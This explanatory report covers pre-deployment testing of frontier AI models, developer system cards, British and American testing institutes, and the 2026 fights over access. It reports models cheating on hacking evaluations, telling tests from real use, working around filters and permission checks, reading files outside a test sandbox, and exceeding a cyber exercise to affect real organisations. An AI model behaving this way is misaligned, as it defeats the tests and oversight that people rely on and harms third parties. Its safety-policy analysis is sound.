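# Who checks frontier AI models before release in countries that cannot test them

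## What testing a frontier model requires and which countries can do it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026), such as writing software, translating a letter and answering a medical question. The frontier moves as models improve, so the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines it by capability and sets no threshold of size or training compute. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a July 2026 report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan describe the production of frontier models as still concentrated in the United States and China. Importing countries, whose people use frontier models from abroad, far outnumber the exporting countries that develop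 them. Most importing countries have no public body able to test a model before it reaches their citizens.

### What the testing consists of

Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of a model's abilities, failures and safeguards before its developer releases it to users. Capability evaluation measures what a determined tester can get a model to do, such as break into a computer network or guide a novice through making a pathogen. Safeguard tests examine the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals or filters on its answers. A red team, people whose job is to attack the system, rewords forbidden requests or hides them inside innocent ones and records how often it gets harmful help. The World Internet Conference recommends that evaluators keep the two results separate, because a model with a dangerous ability behind a good filter differs from a model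 without the ability in that the filter can fail.

Capability and safeguard tests can both miss problems that appear once a hospital or a bank builds the model into a product. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Dias notes that tests of the model alone overlook later retraining, the standing instructions a company adds, and the interface. This matters most in developing countries, where applications often run on open models from elsewhere. Tests in use therefore examine the finished system where people will use it, and the standard for passing depends on the task. When Singaporean authorities paired 17 companies that deploy AI with 16 testing specialists in 2025, acceptable error rates differed sharply between clinical tools and customer service chatbots.

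Much of the daily work of testing is benchmarking. Testers ask the model a fixed set of questions and score its answers, either by hand or with another AI model, called a judge model.

Test results can change how a model is released. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also warn that reliable testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release. A government that only reruns a public benchmark may therefore learn less than the score suggests.

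Some governments have given this work to an AI safety institute (AISI), a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Several use other names; the British one is now called the AI Security Institute. *AI Safety Institutes*, a mid-2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists the early ones in the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and Singapore, along with the European Union's AI Office, which does similar work but is mainly a regulator. Institutes also conduct or sponsor research on how to evaluate models, and share what they learn with other governments, companies and the public. They can run certain tests related to national security that private testers cannot, because those tests require authority to handle sensitive information.

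### The five parts of evaluation capacity

To test a frontier model, a country needs staff, computing power, access to the model before release, language skills and legal standing. It can buy some of these, but the rest depend partly on what a foreign company or government will allow.

Technical evaluation requires people who know machine learning, programming and statistics. Testing for harm in use also requires specialists in the relevant field, and often lawyers and social scientists. Dias, who interviewed 20 practitioners in East and Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa, reports that few people there can afford training and that skilled workers leave for richer countries. Rich countries also struggle to hire. By mid-2024 the British institute had opened an office in San Francisco to be near the engineers it hoped to recruit. Dias compares 2025 allocations of $82 million, $65 million,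 $51 million and $36.5 million for the American, British, EU and Canadian institutes with initial trust-and-safety allocations of roughly $7 million in Brazil and $2 million in India. These figures are only loosely comparable, because the American one comes from a budget request to Congress, which doesn't show what was spent, and "trust and safety" may not cover the same work as an institute's budget. Even so, the gap is so large that it would remain if the figures were considerably wrong.

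Computing power for AI comes mostly from graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run large models. About 75% of the world's GPU clusters are in the United States and 15% in China, according to the mid-2025 figures that Dias uses, and only 33 countries host data centres able to train or run AI. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres of all kinds in Africa, compared with more than 4,438 in the United States. Testers without local chips can rent them. Google's cloud prices in December 2025 ranged from about $500 a month for the weakest GPU option to $64,000 for the strongest. Dias estimates that a standard evaluation of a medium to large model needs at least four to eight GPUs, and that a very large model may need dozens.

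Those hardware needs apply when the tester holds the model's parameters, as with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A closed model runs on its developer's machines, and the tester pays by use. HELM, a Stanford University project, tested both kinds, running 30 models through 42 scenarios with more than 17 million queries. It paid $38,001 for access to the closed models and used an estimated 19,500 GPU hours on the open ones, or about 100 days on a machine with eight GPUs. That is a lot for a university department or a charity, but not for a finance ministry. HELM is an early benchmark, though, and a test in which a model works for hours on a simulated break-in probably costs far more per task. These figures don't cover the whole cost of testing, but computing power seems a smaller obstacle for a government than people or access.

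Access to a closed model is harder to get before release than after. Once the model is on sale, anyone can pay to query it, and Dias puts the cost of a serious evaluation in the thousands of dollars. Before release, only the developer can let a tester in, and in mid-2024 institutes outside the EU often depended on companies' voluntary commitments. What a tester can find also depends on the kind of access. With black-box access, a tester sends questions and reads answers, while white-box access lets the tester inspect the model's internal workings. A version from before the final safety training also helps, because it can reveal abilities that trained refusals would otherwise hide. A tester who first gets access on release day can still publish a warning, but only after the developer has decided to release the model.

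Language skills are slow to assemble. India has more than 120 languages, 22 of them official, and estimates for Africa range from 1,500 to 3,000. Dias describes how researchers adapted a single English test of social bias, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, to India. They went through the question templates by hand, removing, altering and adding items, and annotators checked that the result fitted Indian life. The test then had to be machine-translated into seven languages, checked by human translators and given new scoring measures before it could be used on a model.

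Legal standing is the right to demand a model or its documents, handle the data needed for testing, and act on the result. The EU's AI Office can request information from developers and impose sanctions, which most institutes cannot. Foreign and domestic laws can both restrict testing. The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act bars American companies from giving users' personal communications to foreign authorities, even in anonymised form, unless a legal assistance treaty or similar agreement is in place. To assess AI safety under the data rules of Kenya and neighbouring countries, AICE Africa, a Kenyan research organisation, had to adopt expensive techniques that leave data on local devices. Dias thinks plain anonymisation could have protected privacy equally well for a fraction of the price.

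### Degrees of capacity

Countries differ widely in which of these parts they have. In some, no official has the job. Cai and Guan say that many small island states depend heavily on regulatory templates from UNESCO or a regional organisation. In other countries, a ministry or a data protection regulator has authority over AI but employs nobody who can test a model. It can read a developer's documents and investigate complaints, but it has to largely trust the test results in those documents. Brazil's AI bill, still a proposal when Dias wrote in February 2026, would let regulators accredit outside professionals to carry out assessments.

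An institute with testers but no early access can do more, but it can start only on the day the model is released to the public. An institute is most capable when it has skilled staff, early access and the power to act on what its staff find. Official titles are a poor guide to a country's capacity. India announced an institute in January 2025, and Kenya belongs to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but neither fact shows that the country's testers have had access to a frontier model before its release.

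The World Internet Conference tried to measure such differences in November 2026, in an assessment of 24 countries. Its writing group, mostly from Chinese universities and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, searched public sources for evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has a national safety institute. The group used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators, grouped into six dimensions. The top two tiers stand for "relatively stable arrangements". The assessment covers laws and institutions as they stood on 31 August 2026, and actions such as enforcement that took place between January 2024 and that date.

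| Dimension | Share of ratings in the top two tiers | Weakest indicator (countries in the top two tiers, of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and capacity to implement (7) |
| Risk monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registration and auditing of AI systems (6) |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border risk information and joint exercises (7) |
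| Verification and compliance | 36% | Incident and near-miss reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Risk mitigation and deployment controls (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Data, supply chain and open-source governance (5) |

The 34% is an average across four indicators, not the proportion of countries able to test a frontier model. Each of the 24 countries received four ratings, and about 33 of the 96 ratings were in the top two tiers. Eleven countries reached those tiers on safety research, at most nine each on red teaming and system-level testing, and five on deployment controls.

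The criteria can understate or overstate a government's ability to test. To reach the top two tiers on deployment controls, a country needs a record of having suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a government with able testers but no occasion to intervene would fall short. On red teaming, published results from any domestic institution count, including companies, so a country can score well because a developer has offices there, even if the government tests nothing. Confidential testing leaves no public trace, and the writing group accepts that failing to find evidence of an arrangement does not prove that none exists.

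The sample is also not representative of the world. Of the 24 countries, 13 are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income, and only Egypt, Ethiopia and India are poorer. The writing group chose countries partly for the availability of public information and does not extend its findings to others. Most of the roughly 170 states outside the sample are not high-income, and their capacity is probably lower, but the assessment cannot establish that. An older survey that Dias cites also suggests lower capacity. In that 2024 survey, a United Nations advisory body found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, took part in none of seven leading AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

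### Use in countries that import their models

Use of frontier models has spread much faster than the ability to test them. Dias, using a marketing firm's estimates from February 2026, ranks India second and Brazil third in visits to ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, with 16% and 5.8% of the total. That month OpenAI (2026) said it had more than 100 million weekly users in India. India's initial trust-and-safety allocation is about two US cents per weekly user.

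In November 2026, OpenAI's managing director for India said that the country had risen to first in weekly ChatGPT users and that its number of users had doubled since January (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users*, 2026). He gave no total. If the January number was close to the one OpenAI published in February, India would have about 200 million weekly users.

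Other importing countries use AI far less. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that more than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Many of the governments least able to test models therefore have fewer users to protect, for now. But even 5% of a country with Nigeria's population is more than ten million people.

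A government that cannot test a model itself can rely on results from the developer or another government, as it does by default if it takes no action. It can also impose conditions on the companies that supply or deploy the model, which requires legal authority and some bargaining power but no laboratory. Or it can share the testing with other countries, which divides the cost and brings together speakers of languages that no single institute covers.

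## Relying on the developer's own tests

By the time a frontier model reaches users abroad, its developer has usually tested it, judged the risk acceptable and published some of the evidence. The largest developers aim their most demanding tests at catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, so an importing country gets much better evidence on those than on how the model will behave in local clinics and schools.

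### How a developer decides to release a model

The process starts with a safety framework, a standing document that a company writes before any particular model exists. In it, the company lists the severe risks it will test for and explains how it will respond to them. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last updated in April, the company identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk without extra protection, tests whether a model has reached one, and prepares measures to reduce the risk. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how it meets its legal obligations.

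Developers usually define the capability levels, or thresholds, in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists whose skills are the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. Developers decide which abilities matter by working through possible attacks and estimating the harm. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind drew on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgement. It called the estimates highly uncertain because there is little historical data.

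Developers then test successive versions of the model as they train it. Anthropic includes some "helpful-only" versions, which have no refusal training. Its tests of whether Fable 5.1 could help with weapons had mixed results. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. But when asked to design DNA fragments that get past screening by synthetic DNA companies, it met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic also had specialists plan attacks with the model's help and rate how much it added, from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts found the model about as useful as a knowledgeable colleague, and a third gave it 0.

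Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and brought in outsiders for some. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to bypass the safeguards and get help with hacking, but never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. METR, an independent evaluator, examined how much the model could speed up AI research. Google DeepMind makes a looser commitment, saying it involves external parties "where required or appropriate".

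Someone at the company then has to decide based on this mixture. Anthropic treated Fable 5.1 as having CB-1 abilities and judged, "with some uncertainty", that it fell short of CB-2. It released the model in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has filters that block some work in biology and hacking, while Mythos is the same model with looser filters for vetted organisations.

A developer can release a model that crosses a risk threshold. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model broadly. Importing countries therefore depend on a foreign company to keep those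 protections working long after testing ends.

Outsiders have trouble predicting these decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new system cards at length, complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by feel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November successor to Fable 5.1, asks what higher score on the biology tests would have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks most of the decisions are good but disputes the one on AI research. In September Anthropic had given two reasons for placing Fable 5.1 below that threshold: the model could not replace its researchers, and AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress. By November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. An estimate that close to a doubling could support either decision, and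 Anthropic made the choice. Anthropic can also change the thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated ones for both AI research and novel weapons.

The last step is the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The card for Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages. Google puts its full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in model cards, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Cards also change after release, so an official who relies on one should note which version it was. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 in June and two days later corrected several charts that named the wrong version of the model. OpenAI (2026) revised its card for GPT-6 Astra at least twice in September, once to add an appendix on a new line of always-on agents that run on the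 model.

### What one system card covers

The table lists some of the main tests in the Fable 5.1 card.

| Subject | Who tested | Languages | Country or region examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic, with outside specialists | Not named | None |
| Hacking | Anthropic; three outside firms attacked the safeguards | Not named | None |
| Speeding up AI research | Anthropic and METR | Not named | None |
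| Harmful requests in 16 policy areas | Anthropic | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Russian | None |
| Long conversations about suicide and self-harm | Anthropic | Not named | None |
| Misuse in elections | Anthropic | Not named | None |
| Social bias | Anthropic, using a public benchmark | English | United States |
| Health questions | Anthropic, using public benchmarks | No breakdown | No breakdown |
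| General knowledge | Anthropic, using public benchmarks | 42 in one benchmark, 11 in another | India |

India is the only importing country in the last column, and it is there because of a knowledge test rather than a safety test. The test, MILU, consists of culturally grounded questions in ten Indian languages and English, and Fable 5.1 answered 93.0% of them correctly. The election tests consist of 600 requests, half harmful and half harmless, which Anthropic modelled on real use. The card does not specify which countries' elections they concern.

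Gaps in local testing matter less for weapons and hacking, because a model that can help design a pathogen in English has that ability wherever people use it. Its refusals, however, could be less reliable in some languages than in others, and several governments have worked together to test whether they hold up equally well.

The card gives safety results from outside English only as combined figures for the seven languages, so readers cannot tell whether Fable 5.1 did worse in Hindi than in English. Anthropic acknowledges in the card that "output quality varies by language". Across the seven languages, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user types anything. On Anthropic's own chat service, which has such instructions, the rate was 99.53%. Harmful responses were about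 eleven times as common without the instructions.

Some developers have published far less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared what seven companies had reported about tests for dangerous abilities. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, counted more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Claude 4 Opus and none for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing them, and it has released newer models since, so the comparison is weak evidence about its practice in late 2026.

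Missing evidence is a bigger problem with an open-weight model, because people who download it can remove its refusals and the developer cannot recall it. But an importing country can test such a model without anyone's permission.

### What developers must publish and what they file privately

Until recently, the publication of test results depended largely on developers' promises. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google committed to disclosing its models' capabilities and limitations and to being transparent about its risk assessments. In spring 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. When Fortune (2025) asked about this, a spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". A week later Google still had not published it. By July it had published an account of the model's weapons tests that the Future of Life Institute rated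 as moderately detailed, but people had been using the model since the spring.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law requires a list of the languages the model supports, but it doesn't require test results for any of them.

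SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, and the incident must involve something like a weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control. The definition would not cover a chatbot that gave one patient the wrong dose in each of a thousand clinics.

The European Union's AI Act relies more on private disclosure. Since August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to document its testing and give the documentation to the AI Office on request. It must also explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it. The Act entitles the public only to a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations,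 must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model with systemic risk before releasing it. They publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

| Who receives it | What developers provide |
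|---|---|
| Anyone | Safety frameworks, system cards or similar reports, summaries of training data |
| Businesses that build on a model in the EU | Information about its abilities and limits |
| EU AI Office | Full model reports under the code, test documentation on request, reports of serious incidents |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of catastrophic risk from models that a company uses internally, reports of critical safety incidents |

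The US federal government can also get early access to some models under separate arrangements. A ministry in Africa or South Asia is in the first row of the table, and neither law gives it a right to anything in the other rows. Even the public documents may have gaps, because California lets companies remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security. Anthropic published its August risk report in redacted form, with a section on what it had withheld.

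### A health ministry reads the card

Suppose a company asks Malawi's health ministry to approve a clinic chatbot that would answer patients' questions in English and Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language. The chatbot uses Fable 5.1 through Anthropic's API, which lets other firms' software send requests to the model. No one at the ministry can test a model, so an official reads the system card. The company and its request are invented, but the figures are real.

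The official would probably turn first to the medical results. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 patient conversations with expert-written marking criteria, Fable 5.1 scored 66.7%, or 60% after an adjustment that penalises long answers. On a companion test of 525 conversations written by physicians, it scored 74.2%, or 62.1% after the same adjustment. These are shares of the available marks, so 66.7% does not mean that a third of the patients got bad advice. The scores are useful for comparing models. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, did slightly better on the first test and slightly worse on the second. But another Claude model did the marking, and the official cannot tell from these scores whether the chatbot is safe enough for a clinic.

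The section on suicide and self-harm has more direct consequences for the ministry, because the clinic chatbot uses the API. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately from start to finish in 94% of long test conversations on Anthropic's own chat service, but in only 60% through the API with no system prompt. The margins of error are wide, at 7 and 14 percentage points, but the 34-point gap is larger than both combined. Reviewers found, among other faults, that the model tended to agree that self-harm can bring relief. Anthropic added instructions to its own service to counter this, and it encourages businesses that use the API to add similar safeguards. The ministry now knows to ask the supplier what instructions it has written and whether it has tested them, and could make both a condition of the contract.

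Other findings need a clinician to interpret them. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly a little less often than recent Claude models, mainly because of its answers to questions about illegal drugs. In one case it refused to name a dose for an injection and then described how to inject more safely. Anthropic's graders are deliberately strict about such answers, but a clinic that treats people who inject drugs might want its chatbot to give that advice.

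The card does not cover everything the ministry needs to know. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for the next version, explains that many biology questions go automatically to less capable models if the safeguards flag them. Fable 5.1 has a similar arrangement, which was switched on for the health benchmarks, so those averages already reflect it. The same page states that using Fable models requires data to be kept for 30 days for safety monitoring. The ministry's lawyers would have to check whether patients' messages can lawfully be stored abroad for that long.

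Chichewa appears in the card once, as one of the 42 languages in a general knowledge test called Global MMLU. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% across them. A model that scored 95% in 41 languages and 53% in the last would also average 94.0%, so the figure could hide a serious weakness in one language. There is no sign that Fable 5.1 did that badly in Chichewa, but the average cannot rule it out. The test also uses multiple-choice exam questions, which are very different from a worried parent's description of a child's fever.

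After reading the card, the official can answer these questions:

- How does the model compare with other Claude models on standard medical tests?
- Did Anthropic test for suicide and self-harm, and does the system prompt make a difference?
- Which seven languages did the main test of harmful requests cover?
- What did Anthropic conclude about weapons and hacking, and who else tested for them?

These remain open:

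- Does the chatbot understand patients who write in Chichewa, or who mix it with English?
- Does it respond safely in Chichewa to someone who is suicidal?
- Does its advice follow Malawi's treatment guidelines and suit the drugs that its clinics stock?
- Where does it send a patient in an emergency? For eating disorders, the instructions on Anthropic's own service name an American helpline.
- How does the finished product behave, with the supplier's own instructions and documents added?
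- Who will tell the ministry if the model fails in another country?

No developer could answer all of these questions for every clinic in the world, but answering them doesn't require a laboratory. Chichewa-speaking nurses could begin to answer several of them by using the product for a week.

They might soon have to repeat the work. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, less than ten weeks after Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the new version as faster and cheaper, so the supplier would have good reason to switch. If the ministry took three months to decide, it could approve a model that the supplier no longer wanted to use.

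### The case for relying on developers, and the case against

The best argument for relying on developers is their access. Anthropic could examine Fable 5.1's training data and internal workings, compare versions with and without safety training, and monitor how its own staff used the model. The monitoring found the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it covered. An outside tester with a few thousand questions would probably have missed behaviour that rare.

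Developers also have specialists whom few governments could assemble. One of Anthropic's biology tests compares the model with 57 people from the leading edge of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Having every country repeat such work would be wasteful and perhaps dangerous, since each repetition exposes more people to methods for making weapons.

The argument for relying on the developer's tests is strong for dangerous abilities, which the model has in every market, but much weaker for behaviour in use. The model's score on self-harm rose from 60% to 94% with the instructions Anthropic adds on its own chat service. If results can change that much between two ways of using the same model, one company's test cannot show how the model will behave in all of its markets.

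The most obvious objection is that the company judging the risk also earns money from the release. Developers can reply that they publish many unflattering results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared in one set of tests. In the Fable 5.1 card, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" and disclosed that the model had exploited a flaw to read files outside its test environment. A company that wanted only to advertise would have left these results out. Still, readers cannot know what the company did leave out, and some of the outside testers work under contract to the developer.

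SB 53 gives some protection against outright deception by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the large developers the law covers, so fear of public exposure probably deters them more.

Developers also choose their own tests and decide what the results mean. Anthropic tested a version of Fable 5.1 without refusal training by having it run simulated influence campaigns on social media, including one meant to discourage people from voting. It scored 29.5 out of 32 on that campaign, within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for manipulation. Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive, because the model scored near the top of the scale and its targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sound, and the released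 version refused the task. But Anthropic's interpretation meant that a high score on its own test did not count as crossing its threshold. A government tester would have had the same trouble measuring persuasion, but it would not have had a product to release.

Finally, developers have few duties to users in importing countries. The EU's definition of systemic risk refers to effects on the Union's market, and California's attorney general enforces SB 53, so Malawi can use neither law. Malawians get much of the protection anyway, because Anthropic sells the same model in Europe and elsewhere, with the same filters against weapons and hacking. Where protection depends on language, developers have most reason to test in the languages of large markets. Hindi is one of Anthropic's seven languages, and India is among the countries with the most chatbot users. Chichewa has more than ten million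 speakers, but they bring in little revenue, so Malawi's ministry would probably have to get the chatbot's supplier or a foreign donor to pay for safety tests in Chichewa.

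## Relying on another government's tests

A country that doubts a developer's judgement of its own model can look for a tester with no commercial interest in it. In 2026 the United States and Britain were the two governments that regularly tested American frontier models before release. Both choose their tests mainly to protect their own national security, and other countries learn only what they publish. Britain also depends on American companies being willing to share their models. In September 2026 that willingness was not enough, because the White House asked the companies to hold new models back.

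### How the British institute gets a model and what it tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that changing this would take new legislation. Companies give it access to their models voluntarily. An August 2026 article for the think tank CEPA lists agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

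Companies have reasons to let governments test their models. AISI has recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading developers, and government testers can use national security information that companies don't have. Developers that agree to testing get experts looking for flaws before release. Some have given testers considerable access to their systems. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes work in 2025 in which Anthropic and OpenAI let British and American testers examine and help strengthen their safeguards.

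In October 2024 AISI said it focuses on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. This is sensible for finding new dangers, but a supplier in an importing country may build on an older or cheaper model that no government has tested.

Most of AISI's tests of new models concern hacking, chemical and biological weapons, the model's ability to act on its own, and the strength of its safeguards. In spring 2026, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. AISI also tracks progress across models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in 2025 models began to complete hacking tasks that typically require ten years of experience, up from apprentice-level tasks in 2023.

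In the best-documented test, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. The testers gave it internet access, as they usually did at the time, and it ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident on August 4 and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It then restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed its test design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated October 1, announced that most testing could resume that week. Britain therefore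 went up to eight weeks without running its highest-risk cyber tests on any model, even those it had access to.

AISI's results have measurement problems that also affect any country relying on them. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, by getting answers in ways the testers did not intend. It has also found that models succeed more often when testers let them use more computing power. A model's reported failure to break into a network is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers also state how much computing power they allowed.

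### The American testing body

The US body has had three names. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 its official page was titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a change that seems to date from around the end of September. NIST also now writes "super intelligence", or SI, where it used to write "AI", so the new name does not mean that the centre has stopped testing ordinary commercial models.

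CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new ones in June with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering tests before and after release. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. According to CEPA, the US government has also run a classified benchmarking process since June.

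The centre publishes much less about American models than about Chinese ones. In NIST's list of updates, all the named models that the centre has evaluated since June 2025 are Chinese. The last American model in such a report was OpenAI's o1, which the US and British institutes tested together in December 2024. A foreign official who wants the US government's findings on a current American model will mostly have to rely on what the developer repeats in its system card.

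The centre has also moved closer to the president's staff. In April 2026 the Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials to co-manage it, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on October 12 that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to those two. A bill to establish the centre in law passed a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, an administration can easily change the centre's name, leadership and priorities.

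### How access changed in 2026

In early June, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Within days, Heath (2026) argued in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relied on broad executive discretion and was meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

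On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The label seems fair, since a company that has just seen a competitor forced to withdraw two models has good reason to treat a voluntary request as an order. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

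The White House finalised the framework in August and kept it secret. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then the non-profit Protect Democracy had gone to court for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

In September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving Britain's AISI access. Kelly (2026) reported on September 9, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. AISI did not get early access to these models either, according to press reports summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly,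 2026).

The explanation came on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head was by then helping to run CAISSI. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". AISI had tested earlier models before release, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or US agencies had previously finished early enough for AISI to run its own tests.

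The White House then reversed its decision. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was at least 32 days for Anthropic's models, because the company had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by September 9.

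The reversal removed an obstacle but gave AISI no rights, and it applied only to Britain. Two days later, Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other foreign governments. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the Kenyan or Brazilian government cannot look up whether the rules would let a developer show it a model.

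Countries that depend on British findings lost more in those weeks than their length suggests, because three new models went on sale on September 22 alone, and flaws that AISI might have found in them reached users unfixed. The institute could still test models after release. On September 28 it published a finding that GPT-6 Astra, on sale since early September, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

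Even late testing of Mythos 5.1 was difficult because Anthropic offered it only to a set of American organisations. AISI could test the public version, Fable 5.1, but only with its filters on. Fable 5.1 also runs the clinic chatbot in the Malawi example. The British had checked its predecessors before release but did not check Fable 5.1, and an official in Malawi who assumed otherwise would have had to follow the British technology press to find out.

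### What reaches a third country

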